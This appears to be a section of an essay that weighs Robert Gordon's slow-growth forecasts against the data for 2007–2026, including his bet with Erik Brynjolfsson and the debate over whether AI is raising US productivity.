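These averages include benefits that households don't receive as cash, such as Medicare and Medicaid. The Census Bureau's median household income counts only cash income, before taxes, and has grown more slowly. Gordon pointed out in 2014 that the median had fallen from $53,700 in 1998 to $52,100 in 2012, in 2011 prices, and said that for many Americans his pessimistic predictions "have already become a fact".

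The Census Bureau put median household income at $50,233 in 2007, $56,516 in 2015, $68,703 in 2019 and $83,730 in 2024, in the dollars of each year. Adjusted for inflation with the BEA's index of consumer prices, the median grew about 0.9 percent a year from 2007 to 2024. The true rate is probably nearer 0.7 percent, because the Bureau redesigned its income questions in 2013–14 and the new ones picked up about 3 percent more income. From 2015 to 2024, the median grew 1.7 percent a year, about four times Gordon's forecast of 0.40 percent for median income per person. Households have become slightly smaller, so income per person grew a little faster.

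But nearly all of the gain since 2015 came in the first four years. From 2019 to 2024 the median grew about 0.4 percent a year, the rate he forecast. The 2019 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the Bureau collected it in early 2020, when the pandemic made poorer households harder to reach. Even so, average output per person grew much faster than the median over those five years. Gordon's forecast of the median was wrong for the late 2010s and may have been about right since.

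### How much inequality has risen

Economists disagree about how much inequality rose even in the decades Gordon used for his trend. In *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found a large rise in the top 1 percent's share of income since 1980 and almost no growth in the pretax income of the poorer half of adults. In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), Gerald Auten and David Splinter found a much smaller rise in that share before taxes and little change after taxes and transfers.

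Much of the dispute is about income that doesn't appear on tax returns. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign unreported business income largely in proportion to reported income, so a large part of it goes to people at the top. Auten and Splinter rely more on tax audits, which find much of it among people who report low incomes. The two teams also treat retirement income and government spending differently. None of these choices is obviously right, and small differences in each add up.

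Inequality remains high, but it has not widened as fast as Gordon projected. If the top 1 percent received 20 percent of pretax income in 2007, his assumed gap of 0.5 points a year would have raised their share to more than 26 percent by 2024. Neither side of the dispute estimates a rise that large.

Gordon measured the trend from 1993 to 2012, a choice of years that may have exaggerated it. High earners moved income forward into 1992 and again into 2012 to avoid tax increases due the following year, so the comparison understated top incomes in 1993 and overstated them in 2012. In 2014 Gordon was sure that the stock market's 32 percent gain would take the top 1 percent's share of income to a new high in 2013. In Saez's data the share fell that year, largely because high earners had moved so much income into 2012.

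### The cost of public debt

Gordon deducted 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year for higher taxes or smaller benefits. So far, however, disposable income has grown faster than output per person, by about 0.3 points a year from 2007 to 2024. About 0.1 points of this gap arises because the BEA uses different price indexes for the two measures. Most of the rest comes from faster growth in personal income, which includes government transfers such as Social Security and Medicare.

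Taxes played almost no part, since personal taxes took 12.5 percent of personal income in 2007 and 12.0 percent in 2024, according to DBnomics. Congress raised income taxes on high earners in 2013, but it cut taxes in 2017 and sent households large relief payments in 2020 and 2021. Real disposable income per person jumped to $51,888 in 2021 and fell to $48,712 in 2022 as the payments ended, so a comparison that stops in either year would be misleading.

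Federal debt grew as Gordon feared. He reported that debt held by the public rose from 36.0 percent of GDP in late 2007 to 70.1 percent in early 2012, and by 2025 it was about 100 percent. In 2014 he said only that the fiscal adjustment would come in "some unknown year over the next several decades", so its absence by 2024 doesn't contradict him. But it does mean that his annual deduction has been wrong for the whole period so far. Making the same total adjustment over fewer years would now require a larger deduction in each year.

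## What does the record say about his doubts that AI will bring fast growth?

Gordon's record gives only weak support to his doubts about AI. His forecasts did well in the 2010s, when slow growth continued, and badly after early 2023, when growth sped up. AI probably explains only a small part of that speed-up, so the recent numbers don't show that he is wrong about AI. Even so, he will probably lose a public bet on productivity growth in the 2020s.

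### What Gordon has said about AI

In *The Future of Economic Growth*, Gordon (2015) looked ahead to the American economy in 2040 and sorted the innovations that people expected into four groups. One group was "small robots, artificial intelligence, and 3-D printing", but he discussed only the robots and the printers. He wrote that no robot could drive a delivery truck, choose the right package and leave it on the porch. He expected robots to replace few workers outside factories and warehouses for a long time, and most jobs to still exist in 2040. His list of safe occupations included barbers, waiters, janitors, teachers, doctors and television producers. He expected driverless trucks and taxis to be common by 2040, but thought they would save less labor than people hoped because drivers also load and unload. He dismissed big data as mostly a zero-sum game in which companies use it to take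 customers from each other.

A year later, in his article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he counted AI among the innovations that would produce the 1.20 percent productivity growth he forecast. He had therefore already assumed some useful AI, so better AI systems don't make the forecast wrong unless productivity also grows faster than he predicted.

He held to this view in March 2025, in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*. "It's not going to be a revolution", he said of AI. He expected it to raise productivity, but not the way electricity or computers had. Smartphones and apps had brought only modest gains over the previous twenty years, and he considered them minor compared with replacing horses with trucks. He also doubted that AI could automate a large enough share of tasks to matter much for the whole economy. But he said he would be happy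 if AI's effects surprised him.

The 2015 chapter missed the main development in the technology, which was software that does intellectual work. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Andrew McAfee (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed to him that AI had written essentially all of the company's product Claude Cowork. Even Moll and Imas (2026), who doubt that growth will explode, write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that the capabilities explosion is already happening. They link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

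Gordon's prediction about jobs has held up better. Most jobs still need people, and unemployment averaged only a little over 4 percent in 2025. But the prediction has fourteen years left, and he based it on the manual tasks robots couldn't do, an argument that didn't cover desk jobs.

### The wager with Erik Brynjolfsson

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who studies information technology, has long been the main optimist in this debate. He and Gordon registered a bet on Long Bets, a website for long-range predictions where the stakes go to charity. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stakes are $400, probably $200 from each side, since Long Bets requires equal stakes of at least $200 each, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

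Gordon argued that productivity had grown only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to speed up by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to be right. Brynjolfsson argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that nearly every industry can use and build on, and that it also speeds up discovery. His own research found that customer service agents became up to 34 percent more productive with a language model. "These are the biggest gains I've ever seen", he told Marketplace.

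The threshold is a fair test of Gordon's views. His forecast of 1.20 percent growth for the total economy corresponds to about 1.5 percent for nonfarm business, which is 0.3 points below the threshold.

He has since lost that margin and fallen behind. Ten years of growth at 1.8 percent would raise productivity by 19.5 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, it had already risen about 15.8 percent, at the official rate of 2.2 percent a year. Another 3.2 percent by the end of 2029 would bring it to 19.5 percent. That is about 1.0 percent a year, and Gordon wins only if growth averages less.

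If productivity growth returned to its 2007–19 pace of 1.5 percent, the average for the decade would be about 2.0 percent and Brynjolfsson would win comfortably. He would still win narrowly at the 2010s pace of 1.1 percent, so Gordon would lose the bet even if his own long-run forecast came true from now on.

Data revisions could still change this. A downward revision of 0.2 points, the same size as the upward revision in March 2026, would raise the threshold for the remaining years from 1.0 to about 1.4 percent. The wording is also unclear about whether growth during the first quarter of 2020 counts, but one quarter is unlikely to change a ten-year average by more than 0.1 points.

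Another year like 2022, when productivity fell 1.5 percent according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, could matter more. Productivity would then have to grow about 2.1 percent a year the rest of the time for Brynjolfsson to win, which is roughly its current pace. In August 2026, 14 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance (*Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*). That seems a little low, given how slowly productivity would have to grow for Gordon to win.

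But the bet's terms don't mention AI, so Brynjolfsson could win because of remote work, a change in the mix of industries, or anything else that raises output per hour.

### Whether AI explains the recent speed-up

Brynjolfsson thinks that AI is part of the reason, and explains the delay with the "productivity J-curve", a hypothesis he developed with the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Suppose a company takes 5 percent of its staff off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. It produces about 5 percent less while paying for the same hours, and official statistics don't count most of the value of the new procedures as output, so its measured productivity falls. Once the procedures are in place, the company produces more with the same hours and measured productivity rises quickly. A graph of productivity then dips before it climbs, like the letter J. Brynjolfsson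 points out that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits, though he expects AI to be much faster because it needs no special hardware or skills to use.

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he relied on a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs and fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 percent, which meant that fewer workers were producing more. He said that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

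The official figures that followed were less impressive. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown 2.8 percent between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, close to his estimate, but that the average for 2025 was only 2.2 percent higher than the average for 2024. The bureau first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, but by August the index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* implied a rate of only about 1.6 percent.

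Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest in the answer. He, McAfee and Rock are among the founders of Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. This is a reason to check his interpretation, but the figures he uses are public, so others can interpret them too.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found AI "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", Fortune (2026) reported. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics disagreed. He noted in the same article that output in information and communications had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and inferred that AI was contributing a great deal to productivity growth. That is plausible for those industries, but they are a fairly small part of the economy and are unusually good at using AI.

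Generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, is hard to use as an explanation because productivity grew fastest when the fewest companies were using it. Productivity grew 3.0 percent in 2024, then 2.2 percent in 2025 by the Bureau's first estimate and 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. As late as March 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that only about 6 percent of US companies used the technology, and its economist Joseph Briggs told Marketplace that the effects on the whole economy still looked "quite negligible". For AI to explain why growth in 2024 was 1.5 points above its 2007–19 average, productivity at those companies would have had to grow about 25 points faster than elsewhere, or about 8 points faster if they were three times the average size. Some employees use AI without their company's knowledge, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

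McAfee reports that Rock has a different explanation. Rock thinks the AI now raising productivity is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up in the productivity data. This fits the J-curve, but so would almost any pattern of slow growth followed by fast growth. Supporting the explanation would take direct evidence that companies that invested in machine learning before 2020 have since pulled ahead, which McAfee's article doesn't provide.

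Factories have contributed little to the speed-up. Manufacturing productivity grew only 0.4 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, and at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). So most of the gains must have come from services, where one would expect AI to help first and where remote work would also have helped.

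Syverson's 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group compares productivity growth across sectors with different levels of AI use. Information, finance and professional services use AI the most, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it the least. If productivity growth has risen more in the first group since 2020, the difference may be partly due to AI, but it could also reflect remote work. The sectors that use AI most also have many jobs that people can do from home, and services with many such jobs already led productivity growth in Gordon and Sayed's data for 2020 to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

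Syverson also notes that productivity grew nearly 3.0 percent a year in the boom of 1995–2004, and that other booms linked to general-purpose technologies brought more than 2.5 percent a year for a decade or longer. The current speed-up has reached about that pace, but only for some three years.

Another possibility is that spending on AI, rather than its use, has raised output. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, tested this in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) with the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy. He estimated that building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. The boom in AI stocks, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to 0.6 percent. Since early 2023, however, productivity has risen about 3.5 percent more than it would have at its 2007–19 pace. The spending boom has also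 led firms to hire more people, so it has raised output per hour by less than it raised output. Furman's estimate comes from a single model, but it would have to be several times too low for AI spending to explain most of the speed-up.

Furman thinks AI is beginning to make workers slightly more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large", which seems about right. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, also expect the gains to come mainly in the future. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", meaning a tool that makes research more productive. Most of the recent speed-up remains unexplained, which is awkward for Brynjolfsson and also for Gordon, who didn't expect a speed-up from any source.

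### Large capabilities and moderate growth

Workers can get much faster at some tasks without much change in national productivity. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, compares this gap with the early years of computers. Part of the reason is that those tasks may make up only a small share of the economy. A common way to estimate AI's effect is to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that it improves by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cuts costs by 30 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, productivity rises 1.5 percent in total, or about 0.15 percentage points a year over a decade. If those tasks make up 30 percent of the economy, the gain is 9 percent, or about 0.9 points a year. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Daron Acemoglu and the pair of Philippe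 Aghion and Simon Bunel used this same formula in 2024 but reached very different forecasts because they chose different inputs.

Gordon's doubt about the share of tasks AI can automate concerns one of these inputs. He expressed it in March 2025, based on what AI could do at the time, and AI has improved a great deal since. His conclusion still holds only if companies are slow to use the new abilities or something else holds output back.

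In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a different reason to expect gradual gains from AI. He points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Production involves many steps, and the slow ones ("weak links") limit the whole process. A drug company that can design a molecule in a day still has to wait years for clinical trial results. Jones nonetheless considers it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth. His argument is better than Gordon's comparison with smartphones because it still applies if AI turns out to be extremely capable.

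Moll and Imas reach a similar conclusion about timing. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, though Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10–15 percent. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Ben Moll and a partner have also bet that US output per person will not rise by 15 percent or more within a single year by the end of 2033. They win $60,000 if they are right and lose $240,000 if they are wrong, so the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such a rise below 20 percent.

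Moll and Imas doubt that growth will explode, but they expect much more of it than Gordon did. They call GDP growth of 4–5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline. Gordon's 2016 forecast for output per person, combined with the population growth he expected, implies GDP growth of about 1.4 percent. The typical respondent in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, also doubts that growth will explode but expects 2.5 percent.

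Official forecasters have moved the same way. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office added a productivity gain from AI to its main forecast for the first time. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that this could lead the government to count on tax revenue that never arrives.

### Forecasting turning points

Gordon forecasts by projecting an average of past growth, which works well as long as growth stays near that average and fails when growth shifts to a new pace. By Chicago Booth's figures, US productivity grew 2.7 percent a year in the quarter century after the Second World War, about 1.5 percent in the two decades to 1994, and nearly 3 percent from then until the mid-2000s. Projecting the recent average forward would have given a forecast more than a percentage point too high in the early 1970s and more than a point too low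 in 1994.

His good results for 2007–19 come from a period with no such shift. He was right to expect slow growth to last when many others expected a recovery, but this is little evidence of whether he could recognize the start of a boom. His 2016 forecast makes that harder by leaving the last boom out of the average.

Gordon faced a similar question about computers and the internet in 2000. Productivity growth had sped up after 1995, and many economists were crediting a "new economy" built on these technologies. He disagreed in *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* He attributed 0.54 percentage points of the 1.35-point speed-up to the business cycle, and the rest to the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. He found no speed-up in the other 88 percent of the private economy.

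Productivity then kept growing fast for about four more years, even through the 2001 recession, when a cyclical gain should have disappeared. Gordon had partly changed his mind by 2003. After 2004 growth fell to less than half its boom rate, so the doubts he held in 2000 proved right for about fifteen years after being wrong for about four.

If AI follows the same course, Gordon's growth forecast could be too low even if he is right about the technology. Suppose AI brings a boom like the one of 1996–2004, with productivity in the total economy growing 2.6 percent a year for eight years, and growth then falls back to the slow pace of the 2010s. Productivity growth would average about 1.7 percent a year over 2015–40, half a point above his forecast. AI would only have to match the internet, not electricity, to produce that result.

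One part of his record bears directly on AI. He argued that smartphones, apps and big data would do little for productivity, and through the 2010s he was right, while many people in the technology industry expected more. This is a good reason to be suspicious when impressive products appear but productivity statistics don't improve. But he was right about a single group of technologies, none of which could do a programmer's or a mathematician's work.
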